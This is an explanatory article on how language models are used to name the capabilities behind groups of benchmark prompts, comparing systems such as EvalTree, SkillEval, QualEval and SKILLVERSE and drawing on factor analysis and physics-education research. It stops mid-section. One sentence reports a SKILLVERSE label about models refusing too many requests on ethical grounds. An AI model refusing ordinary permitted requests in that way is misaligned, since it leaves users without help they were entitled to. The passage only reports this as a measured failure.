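# Using a language model to name the capabilities behind groups of prompts, and how reliable the names are

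## What does it mean to name the capability behind a group of prompts?

Researchers and developers evaluate a language model by giving it prompts and scoring its answers. A prompt is one test question or user request, and a benchmark is a collection of prompts with a method for scoring them. The usual result is one number, the share of prompts that the model answered correctly. To learn more from the same answers, some evaluators in recent years have sorted the prompts into groups, had a language model name the capability each group requires, and reported a separate score under each name. A capability here is whatever a solver must be able to do to answer a prompt well. Many researchers call this a "skill".

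A capability label is a short phrase that names the capability behind a group of prompts. Typical labels are "computing molar mass" and "applying constitutional law". The language model that writes the label is the labelling model, which need not be one of the models under evaluation. Labels read like plain facts about the prompts, so readers can easily treat them as facts about the models that fail those prompts. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the prompts were grouped and on what the reader takes the label to mean.

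### What one score hides

A benchmark usually mixes many capabilities, and a model can be good at some and poor at others. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the problems that required counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% of those that required analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Someone who wanted help with surveying would care about the lower figure, which the overall score doesn't show.

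Averages can also make different models look alike. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared three leading models of that year, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, across twelve benchmarks. Their overall accuracies were within 0.4% of one another. But Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two on prompts that involved computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate on prompts that involved applying constitutional law.

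*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a plain average counts every prompt equally towards a single ability. The result therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard prompts that the benchmark's makers happened to include.

Breaking the score up answers these complaints only if somebody knows which prompts call for which capability, and that is harder than it sounds.

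### Six prompts and two ways to sort them

Take six invented prompts, three from chemistry and three from law.

| | One fact to recall | Several steps to deduce | Several conditions to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemistry** | What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | Burning 1.6 g of a hydrocarbon gives 4.4 g of carbon dioxide and 3.6 g of water. What is its simplest formula? | Suggest a solvent that does not burn easily, boils below 60 °C and does not mix with water. |
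| **Law** | In which year did the UK Parliament pass the Human Rights Act? | An English seller posts a withdrawal of an offer on Tuesday. The buyer posts an acceptance on Wednesday. The withdrawal arrives on Thursday. Is there a contract? | Draft a confidentiality clause of under 60 words that binds both sides, ends after two years and allows disclosure to regulators. |

The rows group the prompts by topic, or what they are about on the surface, and the columns group them by capability. Both groupings are coherent, and a labelling model could easily name either. It might name the columns "recalling a single fact", "multi-step deduction" and "satisfying several constraints at once". It might name the rows "chemistry" and "law" or, if asked for capabilities, "applying chemical knowledge" and "applying legal knowledge". Those last two names are phrased as capabilities but give no more information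 than the topic names.

The choice of grouping determines which differences between models an evaluator can see. Suppose model A answers everything correctly except the solvent and the clause, and model B answers everything correctly except the hydrocarbon and the contract. Each gets four out of six, with two out of three in chemistry and two out of three in law, so their scores are the same in each row but differ by column. A third model, trained on very little law, might miss the whole bottom row, and grouping by subject would then be more informative, so neither grouping is the correct one in general.

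*Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) describes the same mismatch in real collections. A heading such as "Mathematics" covers both rote recall and long derivations, while prompts that need long derivations appear under many subjects. Moayeri and colleagues distinguish a skill, which concerns "how" a solver must operate, from a surface attribute, which concerns "what" the prompt addresses. They add that the skill often becomes visible only in the solution. The tungsten and hydrocarbon prompts share a vocabulary, and a reader has to start solving the second one to notice how little they have in common.

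This matters for any automatic method, because an algorithm that sorts texts needs a measure of how similar they are. The common choice is to compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A cluster is a group of prompts or labels that an algorithm has put together because they are similar by such a measure. Embedding the six prompts as written would probably produce the two rows, since chemical words resemble other chemical words. Embedding a short description of how to solve each prompt would be more likely to produce the columns.

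A prompt can require more than one capability. The contract question calls for deduction, but the solver must first know the rule of English law that an acceptance sent by post takes effect on posting, and a withdrawal only on arrival, so the prompt belongs under recall too. An assignment is the claim that a given prompt requires a given labelled capability. Researchers in educational testing call the full table of assignments a Q-matrix. It has a row for each prompt, a column for each capability, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The contract question would have a 1 under recall, a 1 under deduction and a 0 under constraints. All the prompts with a 1 in the same column form a slice, and evaluators report a model's accuracy over the slice under that capability's label. A slice of two or three prompts would give them very little information. Moayeri and colleagues compared their three models only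 on slices of at least 100 prompts.

### Why evaluators ask a model for the names

Some people still write the tags themselves. MMBench, a 2023 benchmark for models that read images, came with hand-made "ability" tags. ExpertLongBench (2025), a benchmark of long expert-level writing tasks, defines eight general skills, including information aggregation and information condensing.

Moayeri and colleagues object that tagging takes more work as prompts become more numerous and more difficult. As a result, few benchmarks have such tags, and each team invents its own, so the tags of two benchmarks can't be pooled even where their prompts test the same things. Their own collection held about 46,000 prompts, some of which require expertise that most readers lack. For example, one asks about notes on a musical staff, and the solver must first recognise a treble clef. Zeng and colleagues add that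 newer collections come from real conversations, as in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public send requests to models and vote on the answers. Such requests can call for capabilities that nobody listed beforehand.

A labelling model can read every prompt, in any field, and can describe a demand that no one had listed beforehand. But the evaluator gives up an agreed meaning for the names. A team that defines eight skills has at least written eight definitions. When a model writes thousands of phrases, someone has to work out afterwards what a person claims by using them.

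### Earlier practice in education and statistics

Education researchers have worked on this problem for more than forty years. Around 1980, Kikumi Tatsuoka began work on a method that describes each exam question by its attributes, which are the knowledge and subskills it requires. The Q-matrix comes from that work. *Kikumi Tatsuoka* (2003), from Teachers College, Columbia University, illustrates the method's purpose with two students who both scored 500 on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Joe had trouble combining material from two passages and following complex grammar, while Nancy had trouble drawing together scattered information and applying background knowledge, so they needed different teaching despite their equal scores.

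Statisticians later built a family of methods on such tables, called cognitive diagnosis models, which use a person's right and wrong answers to estimate which attributes that person has mastered. Arda and colleagues apply one of these methods to language models. In education, experts usually fill in the table by judgement, but Arda and colleagues have a language model propose the skills. They note that errors in the table feed directly into the predictions.

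Psychologists who studied mental tests found groups of tests first and named them afterwards. They used factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations among many measurements with a few hidden variables, called factors. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) reported on nine psychological tests that fell into two clusters. One contained all the verbal tests, and he had little doubt about calling it "verbal ability". The other contained tests such as mazes and picture completion, and he tentatively called it "manipulation".

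In another of Thurstone's examples, about 380 students had filled in eleven questionnaires on social issues, and their answers shared one strong factor. Students who favoured the church also tended to favour prohibition and Sunday observance, and to oppose birth control and easy divorce. Thurstone found this factor harder to name, and could not decide whether it was "conservatism or religion". Data from more students would not have settled the question, because both names fitted the same pattern.

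A deeper reason for his caution was that the correlations determine how many factors are necessary but not what the factors are. An analyst can rotate the axes and reproduce the same correlations from a different set of factors. He preferred to name clusters of tests, because a cluster stays together however the axes are rotated. Naming clusters avoids the rotation problem, but it doesn't settle whether to call a cluster "conservatism" or "religion", or, for the six prompts, whether a cluster that contains the hydrocarbon question is about chemistry or deduction.

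Computer scientists met the same difficulty with topic models, statistical methods that find sets of words that tend to occur together in documents. (A "topic" here is a weighted list of words, which is narrower than the topic of a prompt.) A list that begins with "play, film, movie, theater" is easy to name, but many lists are not. *Automatic Labeling of Multinomial Topic Models* (2007) describes earlier labels as written by hand "in a subjective way", proposes an automatic method, and tests it with a user study.

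In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) observed that researchers routinely assumed the word lists were meaningful but rarely measured whether they were. They inserted an unrelated word among the top words of a list and asked people to find it, which is easy only if the other words belong together. The models that best predicted unseen text often had less interpretable lists. A grouping can therefore predict well even when the names people give it mean little, and capability labels carry the same risk.

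### Three claims behind one label

Suppose a labelling model labels the hydrocarbon and contract prompts "multi-step deduction". A reader can take at least three claims from that label, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The most modest claim is that the prompts share a description, meaning that the phrase fits these two better than it fits the other four. Someone can check this by reading the prompts beside the label. Some labels are meant only as shared descriptions. Wu and colleagues formed their clusters from embeddings and records of which model gave the better answer to each prompt. They then had GPT-5.2 summarise the topics and apparent demands of selected groups, and people verified the summaries. They used the summaries only for interpretation, so a wrong one would not have changed any cluster or score. For the same reason, good predictions from the clusters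 are evidence for the grouping but not for the wording of the summaries. "Chemistry" would also pass as a shared description of the top row, so passing this check does not show that a label names a capability.

A stronger reading is that solving the prompts requires the capability, so the checker has to think about solutions. Arda and colleagues showed three annotators with engineering degrees a question and a skill name, and asked whether answering the question required the skill. They acknowledge that this check can identify a skill that does not belong, but not a needed skill that is missing from the table. For example, approving "multi-step deduction" for the contract question would not reveal that "recalling the rule on posted acceptances" was missing.

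"Requires" is also a stricter word than "involves", and what a prompt requires depends partly on which model is answering it. One question in Arda and colleagues' data was assigned two skills, keeping to a word count and adapting dialogue into Urdu. Among models that, by their estimate, had mastered the word-count skill but not the Urdu one, 97% answered correctly, so most evidently didn't need to have mastered the Urdu skill. Similarly, a model that saw the hydrocarbon problem in training may remember the answer instead of deducing it.

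Most people want to infer from a label that a model that fails these prompts lacks the named capability. Zeng and colleagues define a weakness as a capability on whose prompts a model performs poorly. By that definition, a low score on the slice is enough, provided the prompts are assigned correctly. In ordinary speech, a weakness also means that the missing capability caused the failures, which a low average cannot establish. Moayeri and colleagues warn that a model may do badly on one skill's slice because of a different skill that often occurs in the same prompts. For example, Model B answered both simple recall questions correctly, but its recall score drops to two out of three once the contract question also counts as recall, and it may have failed that question for reasons unrelated to memory.

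To support the claim about the model, an evaluator has to separate the capability from whatever else the prompts require. Moayeri and colleagues did this by turning a single step of a worked solution into its own question. For model B, the evaluator could add the atomic masses to the hydrocarbon prompt and the rule on posted letters to the contract prompt, then ask again. If the model now answers both correctly, it could already make the deductions but lacked the facts.

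## How does a language model turn prompts into capability labels?

Producing capability labels involves writing names and sorting prompts into groups, and researchers have done these in different orders. The order affects the labels because it determines which prompts the model sees when it writes a name. A model that sees only one prompt can describe it closely but can't identify which features it shares with the rest of the benchmark. When researchers group the prompts first, the model tries to name what the members of each group have in common, so the grouping largely determines what the label can be.

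Five procedures cover most of the published systems.

| Procedure | What the labelling model sees | What it writes | How the groups form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, then group | One prompt, sometimes with a solution | One or a few phrases | An algorithm groups similar phrases |
| Solve, then label | One prompt | A worked solution, with a capability named at each step | Prompts that share a label form a slice |
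| Group, then name | Several prompts from one group | A name for the group | Before the naming |
| Name a factor | Descriptions of whole tasks, with statistics | A name for each factor | A statistical analysis of many models' scores |
| Label critiques | Short statements about what answers got right or wrong | A name for each cluster of statements | An algorithm groups similar statements |

### Labelling each prompt, then grouping the labels

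EvalTree, a system built by Zeng and colleagues, starts by labeling single prompts. GPT-4o mini reads a prompt and its reference solution, then writes one phrase that begins with an "-ing" verb. The phrase is supposed to name a specific skill and cover the key aspects of the solution, but leave out "any context or specifics from the question or solution". Because the model sees the solution, it can describe how to solve the prompt without solving it. Two of the benchmarks had only final answers, so Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's own worked responses as the solutions, and they note that these may contain errors.

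An embedding model then embeds each label. The grouping no longer uses the prompts themselves, so two prompts end up together only if their labels have similar wording or meaning.

K-means groups the labels into a number of clusters chosen in advance. It places that many centres among the embeddings, assigns each label to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its labels, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Since nobody knows beforehand how many capabilities a benchmark contains, Zeng and colleagues run K-means for every number of clusters from two to ten and compare the results by their silhouette scores.

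The silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For one label, let *a* be its average distance to the other labels in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the labels in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A label with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6. The score is negative when a label lies closer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own. The score for the whole division is the average over all labels. EvalTree keeps the division with the highest score, turns each cluster into a branch of a tree, and splits each branch again in the same way. When no division of a branch has a positive score, EvalTree stops splitting that branch and attaches its prompts directly to it.

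Zeng and colleagues also tried building the tree from the bottom up, by repeatedly joining the closest labels. This always produces two branches at each fork, and sometimes it left very few prompts on one side and most of the benchmark on the other.

GPT-4o mini names the branches last. It reads the labels directly beneath a branch, without the prompts, and writes one phrase that covers all of them and adds nothing new. It then uses the branch names to name the next level up. Because the instructions ask for the union of the labels below, some names are loose. One branch of the tree for MATH is named "Solving and manipulating algebraic, quadratic, and probability equations", which may well cover everything beneath it, but it's hard to say what single capability it describes. A mistake in a low-level label can also affect the names above it, since the model never goes back to the prompts.

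EvalTree gives each prompt one label, so each prompt sits on one branch at each level. The contract question from the opening example could not count under both recall and deduction. Arda and colleagues needed a Q-matrix, where a prompt can require several capabilities, so their system SkillEval has GPT-4o mini write two to four phrases for each prompt. The model receives the prompt's text and the names of the benchmark and subtask, but no solution. Across 9,523 prompts from five benchmarks, it wrote an average of 2.9 phrases per prompt, with 13,276 distinct phrases in total.

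There were more distinct phrases than prompts, so the raw labels were useless for computing scores, and the scores depended almost entirely on how Arda and colleagues merged the phrases. They used hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with each phrase in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. They stopped at 100 clusters and treated each as a capability. A prompt counts as requiring a capability if at least one of its phrases is in that cluster. Phrases written for the same prompt often fell into the same cluster, so the average prompt ended up with about 1.5 capabilities instead of 2.9. The clusters vary widely in size. Thirty-six contain fewer than ten prompts, while one named "Truthfulness of Nested Statements" contains 1,880.

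Arda and colleagues settled on 100 capabilities as a compromise between performance and names that people could read. They tried seven values between 50 and 500 and measured how well the resulting tables predicted models' answers to new prompts. The AUC, which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, stayed between 0.716 and 0.721. Because it varied so little, a list of 300 narrower capabilities would be about as defensible.

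In the same study, the silhouette score was also a poor guide to which clustering algorithm to use. At 50 clusters, K-means scored 0.144 and the study's chosen algorithm scored only 0.053, yet the chosen algorithm gave the best predictions at every number of clusters tested. EvalTree uses the score to choose how many branches to make, not which algorithm to use, so this result doesn't show that its trees are wrong. But the score describes only the geometry of the embeddings, so a clean separation between chemistry labels and law labels would produce a high score.

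### Solving first, then reading off the capabilities

The capabilities a prompt requires may be apparent only from its solution, so Moayeri and colleagues had GPT-4o (May 2024 version) solve each prompt and label its own solution. They instructed the model to work in steps that each use a single skill. For each step, the model writes down the skill, the evidence it used and the conclusion it reached.

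The model also has to give each skill at least three names, from broad to narrow. For the musical prompt, identifying the clef is labeled "Visual Recognition", "Symbol Identification" and "Treble clef recognition", under the general heading "Perception". The narrow name describes the step more precisely, but the broad one will recur in many other prompts, which makes its slice large enough to measure. The instructions include a complete worked example, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers corrected.

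Across the whole collection, this produced 202,000 steps, or between four and five per prompt. Those steps received 690,000 labels, a little over three each, of which 128,000 were distinct.

Prompts that share a label already form a slice, so Moayeri and colleagues only had to merge labels that were nearly identical, with a similarity of at least 0.95 between their embeddings. "Trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation" just meet that threshold. They named each merged cluster after the member closest to its centre, so no model had to write a summary. Merging raised the number of labels that each covered at least 100 prompts from 278 to 332. Almost all of the 128,000 distinct labels were therefore too rare to support a score. Pooling the benchmarks gave them 51% more slices than they could have formed within single benchmarks.

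Because each step has several names, the slices overlap heavily. A prompt with a treble clef also counts under symbol identification and visual recognition. Three low scores under those names may come partly from the same failed prompts, so a reader shouldn't count them as three separate findings.

GPT-4o may label a solution that is wrong. Moayeri and colleagues point to an error in one of their own examples, where the model misidentified the notes on the staff but still listed the right skills for the steps. This plausibly holds more generally, since a student who makes a slip in long division has still shown that the problem calls for long division. It would not hold if the model misidentified the type of problem, and Moayeri and colleagues accept that the labels may become less accurate on harder benchmarks. They recommend checking the labels whenever someone applies the method to a new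 collection.

### Grouping first, then naming the group

An evaluator can also group the prompts before any model writes a label, as Wu and colleagues did, and then show the labelling model several prompts from a group at once. The simplest grouping separates the prompts a model failed from the ones it solved. Zhong and colleagues designed TextDiff in 2022 to describe how two collections of text differ, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it to compare with their own system. They gave GPT-4o 50 prompts that the evaluated model had failed and 50 that it had solved, all with reference solutions, and told it to write exactly 20 weaknesses. GPT-4o mini then judged which prompts in the benchmark tested each weakness, and Zeng and colleagues kept the weaknesses whose prompts the evaluated model did worst on.

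The second pass is necessary because the first must produce 20 weaknesses even if the failures don't have 20 things in common. The first pass also uses only 100 prompts because GPT-4o's input length is limited. A weakness that affects 2% of failures would probably appear in at most one of the 50 failed prompts, which is little evidence of a pattern.

QualEval, which Murahari and colleagues published in 2024, groups prompts only temporarily, to produce a list of capabilities. In the version that Zeng and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, a program randomly divides the benchmark into batches of up to 20 prompts, and GPT-4o mini lists the capabilities it finds in each batch. The program joins the lists, and the model condenses them in stages until 20 capabilities remain. The model then rates each prompt's relevance to all 20, from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). Finally, an optimisation algorithm assigns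 each prompt to exactly two capabilities, maximising total relevance while keeping the number of prompts assigned to each capability roughly proportional to that capability's total rating.

This gives a list short enough to read in a minute, and the labelling model sees the whole list when it rates a prompt, which it never does in EvalTree or SkillEval. The last step introduces some distortion, because a prompt gets two capabilities whether it requires one or four.

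Rating every prompt against every candidate name is also expensive. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, Zeng and colleagues spent about eight times as much on language models with QualEval as with EvalTree, and about twenty times as much with TextDiff.

### The hydrocarbon and the contract

The hydrocarbon and contract prompts from the opening example both need several steps of deduction, and they show how much the order matters. The labels below are invented, but each follows the instructions of the system named beside it.

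| Instructions | Hydrocarbon prompt | Contract prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | Determining an unknown composition by converting measured amounts into a ratio | Determining whether parties reached agreement by applying timing rules to a sequence of messages |
| SkillEval | Deriving empirical formula from masses of combustion products; converting product masses into amounts of each element | Applying postal acceptance rule to contract formation disputes; ordering offer and acceptance communications by legal effect |

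The EvalTree labels leave out most of the prompts' subject matter. Both describe reaching a conclusion by applying rules to given information, so their embeddings might be close enough for K-means to put them in one cluster. The label for the tungsten prompt would be something like "recalling a specific symbol" and would fall in a different cluster. This grouping depends on the other labels in the collection. If the benchmark also contained 200 prompts about chemical quantities, K-means would probably group the hydrocarbon label with the labels for those prompts instead.

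The SkillEval labels keep the subject matter because the instructions require it. "Combustion products" and "contract formation" have little in common as phrases, so the two prompts would probably go into different clusters even in a small collection.

If an evaluator instead groups the prompts first, using embeddings of their original text, the hydrocarbon prompt would probably join the other two chemistry prompts. A labelling model that reads those three together might write "applying chemical knowledge to identify substances". That label fits all three but leaves out multi-step deduction, which only one of them requires. The contract prompt would likewise be grouped and labelled with the other two legal prompts. Even a well-written instruction about capabilities can't recover the deduction group at this stage, because its prompts are already in separate groups.

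Grouping the prompts by which ones a model failed gives yet another result. Model B in the opening example failed only these two prompts. Shown the two failures beside the four successes, a labelling model could easily write "multi-step deduction". But it could also write "answering questions about a described situation", because both failed prompts contain a short scenario before the question and none of the others do. More failed prompts might show which name is better. With only two, either name is a guess, much like Thurstone's "conservatism or religion".

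### Naming a statistical factor

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies factor analysis, the method Thurstone used, to the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks. Each task is a whole benchmark or part of one, so this procedure works at a much coarser level than the others.

The analysis treats each score as a weighted sum. For model *i* and task *j*, with all scores put on a common scale,

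score(*i*, *j*) = θ(*i*, 1) λ(*j*, 1) + … + θ(*i*, 8) λ(*j*, 8) + a remainder particular to the task.

Here θ(*i*, 1) is model *i*'s level on the first factor, and λ(*j*, 1), called a loading, measures how strongly that factor influences scores on task *j*. Two tasks have high loadings on the same factor when the same models tend to do well on both. Maimon and colleagues used a version of factor analysis that accounts only for what tasks share and leaves the rest in the remainder. They kept eight factors, using two common rules of thumb that require each factor to account for more variation than a single task does and the factors together to explain 85% of the variation.

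Varimax was chosen to address the rotation problem that Thurstone described. It rotates the factors so that each loads strongly on a few tasks and weakly on the rest. This makes the factors easier to name, but it doesn't make them a more accurate description of the underlying capabilities.

For each factor, Maimon and colleagues selected the tasks with unusually large loadings, roughly the top 16%. They gave the labelling models these loadings and a short description of every task, but none of the prompts. They told the labelling models to label each factor "as a skill" and to consider both positive and negative loadings. A negative loading means that models with more of the factor tend to do worse on the task. The researchers then edited the suggested names. The paper consistently names DeepSeek-R1 as one of the two labelling models, but identifies the other as GPT-4o in the main text and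 as o3-pro in an appendix.

The eight names are general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following and generation, domain question answering, social and ethical judgement, precision and fidelity, and graduate-level reasoning. Some of these groupings would be hard to find from the texts alone. For example, the precision factor combines mathematics problems with a task based on summaries of long stories. TriviaQA and GPQA are both question-answering datasets, but they load on different factors.

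The grouping therefore rests on how models behave, which is an advantage over grouping prompts by similar wording, but naming the group is more speculative. Maimon and colleagues suggest that mathematics and summarising both reward exactness. They also report that every model with a very high score on this factor had trained on synthetic, step-by-step mathematics and logic examples. The factor could therefore reflect similar training among the models as much as a demand the tasks share, and a labelling model that reads only task descriptions cannot tell the difference. Maimon and colleagues treat the labels as summaries for readers and use the loadings and factor scores in all their calculations.

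### Labelling critiques of answers

*SKILLVERSE* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names what went right or wrong in models' answers, whereas all the procedures so far name what a prompt or task demands. A critic model, usually Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads a prompt with two models' answers and writes a free-form critique. Because language models are unreliable at some checks, such as counting words, programs do those checks first and pass the results to the critic.

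In one example from Tian and colleagues, a user asks for a ten-day family itinerary covering two to five cities in Eastern Europe, written in a tone that will engage teenagers. The critic faults one model for including Germany, which the critic places in Central Europe, and the other for writing too formally. A language model then breaks the critique into what the researchers call atomic judgements. Each judgement gives the name of the model, then "succeeded", "partially succeeded" or "failed", then one specific task. The complaint about formality becomes a statement that model B failed to write in an engaging tone.

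Only the last part of the statement goes into the embedding, so "write in an engaging tone" has the same embedding whether or not the model succeeded. Agglomerative clustering joins similar tasks into a tree. Tian and colleagues cut the tree at two heights, for broad and narrow categories, and have a language model write a label summarising each cluster. A model's score for a label is the share of judgements of it in that cluster that are positive. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, scored 87.8% for "write jokes" and 64.8% for "write within word limit".

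Some of the resulting labels, such as "be concise and to the point" and "not refuse too many requests due to ethical concerns", would be unlikely to come from reading prompts. Users rarely ask a model not to refuse, so this demand becomes apparent only after a model has refused. One prompt can also yield many judgements, which suits long requests such as the itinerary better than a single phrase would.

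However, the list of capabilities now depends on the answers and on what the critic notices. If the critic never mentions a demand, the list omits it, even if the prompt states it plainly. A different set of models also produces a somewhat different tree. When Tian and colleagues ran the procedure separately on three families of models, they got 54, 58 and 55 clusters. To compare models across trees, they match two clusters only if their centres are close and their regions overlap substantially. Without the overlap condition, a single stray judgement in the middle of a cluster of a thousand would match the whole cluster.

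### How the instructions shape the labels

The instructions that Arda and colleagues wrote for SkillEval's labelling model are unusually detailed. Each label must have five to ten words and combine a specific mental process with a specific subject area. They forbid labels such as "logical reasoning", "problem solving" and "reading comprehension", and any label that would apply to more than 15% of a benchmark. If 100 or more prompts in a 10,000-prompt test would share a label, the model should break it down further.

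These rules prevent the emptiest labels, but they also rule out some reasonable ones. "Multi-step deduction" and "recalling a single fact", the column headings in the opening example, would both be rejected as too general. A benchmark labeled under these instructions could therefore test a general capability for deduction even if no label names it. By contrast, the instructions of Moayeri and colleagues include "Logical Deduction" as a sample answer and require several names per skill, which makes broad labels almost certain to appear.

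The model also can't know whether a label passes the specificity test, because it reads one prompt at a time and has to guess how many others would share the label. Merging the labels into clusters then undoes much of the test's effect. Of the 1,880 prompts under "Truthfulness of Nested Statements", 1,836 come from BBH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks that supplied 5,761 prompts in all. The final label therefore covers about 32% of that benchmark, more than twice what the instructions allowed for a single phrase. The specificity of the final labels depends at least as much on the decision to stop at 100 clusters as on the wording of the instructions.

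Showing the labelling model the benchmark's name influences its labels more subtly. SkillEval's instructions also list sample labels for each of the five benchmarks. For GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, one sample is "predicting reaction products via retrosynthetic analysis". For IFEval, which contains writing instructions that a program can check, one is "enforcing exact word count in structured output". A model that knows a prompt comes from IFEval and has read three sample IFEval labels has a strong hint about what to write. In the finished clusters, 414 of the 418 prompts under "Word Count Constraints" come from IFEval, and 429 of the 451 under "Quadratic Formula" come from MATH. Much of this separation between benchmarks must be genuine, since few science questions limit the number of words in an answer. A run without the benchmark names and sample labels would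 show how much of the rest comes from the hints.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the effect of changing the instructions by comparing their solve-first method with a simple request to list the relevant skills without answering the question. On 1,195 prompts, solving first produced an average of 9.98 distinct labels per prompt, compared with 6.32 for the simple request. In about 4% of cases, the simple request produced no labels because GPT-4o answered the question instead. The simple request also produced narrower labels, with about 58% matching fewer than ten prompts in the full collection, compared with 50% for the solve-first method.

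The comparison probably favors the solve-first method somewhat. Moayeri and colleagues judged how narrow a label was by counting the prompts that had a very similar label in their existing collection, which they had produced with the solve-first method. A label in a different style would have fewer matches even if it described an equally common skill. The solve-first instructions also differed by including a request for several names per skill, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference in breadth.

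Arda and colleagues tested how much seeing a reference solution changes the labels a model gives. They ran the same instructions with and without the solution on 2,470 prompts from MATH and GPQA. For each prompt, they measured the overlap between the two sets of labels by dividing the number of words the sets shared by the number of distinct words across both. Labels produced with and without the solution had an overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.73 for two runs without it, so adding the solution changed the labels far more than repeating the run did.

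It is less clear whether including solutions improved the labels. GPT-4.1 mini compared the two sets of labels for 600 prompts, twice each, with the order reversed the second time, and gave a consistent preference in 357 cases. Its preferences split almost evenly overall, but it favoured the labels written without solutions on MATH, in 59% of cases, and those written with solutions on GPQA, in 61%. One possible explanation is that a small model can infer what a mathematics problem requires from the question alone, while a graduate-level science question reveals less about what it requires. Arda and colleagues kept the version without solutions, which also works for benchmarks that don't supply any.

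## Do the labels capture capability or only topic?

In the table of six prompts, every capability appears under both subjects, so an evaluator could tell whether a model struggled with law or with deduction. Few real benchmarks have that balance. A benchmark might have 100 chemistry prompts that all need several steps of deduction and 100 law prompts that all need a single fact. A model that scores 40% on the chemistry and 80% on the law may be weak at deduction or weak at chemistry. The labels "multi-step deduction" and "chemistry" would cover the same prompts, so they would receive the same score. More prompts of the same two kinds would not help, and the evaluator would need some chemistry prompts that require only recall or some law prompts that require deduction.

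In SkillEval, Arda and colleagues found 30 of their 100 capabilities in only one of the five benchmarks, including 13 only in IFEval and nine only in GPQA. Many of the others come mostly from one benchmark. For example, 442 of the 488 prompts under "Structural Isomers in Organic Compounds" come from GPQA, and that label could name a chemistry topic as easily as a capability.

A balanced benchmark would not entirely remove the problem, because a labelling model works from a prompt's text, which usually makes the subject obvious but often doesn't reveal the capability. Psychologists studied how people cope with the same difficulty long before language models were given the task.

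### How students and physicists sort the same problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. They couldn't use pencil and paper, so they had to judge the method without working out the answer. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, and both produced nearly the same categories when they repeated the task.

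The categories themselves were very different. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight PhD students paired two problems that shared few words and would look nothing alike in a diagram, but that can both be solved using conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates. One explanation Chi and colleagues offer is that the PhD students had to think further into each problem to see which principle applied.

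The objects in those 24 problems may still have been correlated with the principles needed to solve them, so Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the same kinds of object appeared under different physical laws. Two of the new problems differed only in the final question. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the set entirely by surface features. A professor who had already thought through the solutions matched the intended laws on all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between, using principles but separating force problems that involved different objects. Each result comes from one person, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

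The student with one mechanics course called one group "Conservation of Energy". Both problems in it were worded in terms of energy, but they are solved by conservation of momentum. Anyone who saw only the group's name would have thought an expert wrote it. A labelling model can make the same mistake whenever a prompt mentions a method that its solution doesn't need, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the label alone.

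Chi and colleagues also asked two physicists and two novices which features of a problem had led them to their approach. The novices mentioned things named in the text, such as friction and gravity. The physicists mentioned conditions they had to infer, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. But when eight graduate students and eight other novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the two groups chose largely the same words. This suggests that both groups noticed the relevant clues, but only the experts could draw the right inference from them.

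Later studies found this contrast to be less sharp. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on underlying principles when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but that surface similarity still made their judgements worse. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) describes replications in which advanced novices used both surface features and principles. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, tested three whole classes, using some problems from the 1981 study, and got results that differed from that study's. So sorting by topic or by capability is a matter of degree, even for people.

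In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) calls the experiment notoriously hard to replicate. He gave its sorting instruction to GPT-5 Thinking, along with 60 multiple-choice questions from two final exams. The model sorted them into categories such as "Momentum & collisions", "Fluids & buoyancy" and "Circuits", which Kortemeyer judged "topic-oriented and solution-relevant" and clearly unlike a novice's. The categories also resemble the contents page of an introductory physics textbook. In an introductory course, topic and method are nearly the same, since questions about circuits need the methods for circuits, so sorting by either would have produced similar lists. Only a set that mixes objects and laws, like the 20 specially written problems, could show which one the model used.

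### Searching by label

Moayeri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that labels written from text add information beyond the text itself. They took 20 skills from MMBench, the image benchmark with hand-made tags, and used each one to search other benchmarks for prompts that required it. One search compared the name of the skill with the labels that GPT-4o had written while solving each prompt. Other searches compared it with an embedding of the prompt's image, its question, or both, and with surface attributes, such as the type of image and the subject of the question. To get these attributes, they told GPT-4o to describe the content without listing the skills needed. They also tried the hand-assigned categories in MMTBench, another image benchmark.

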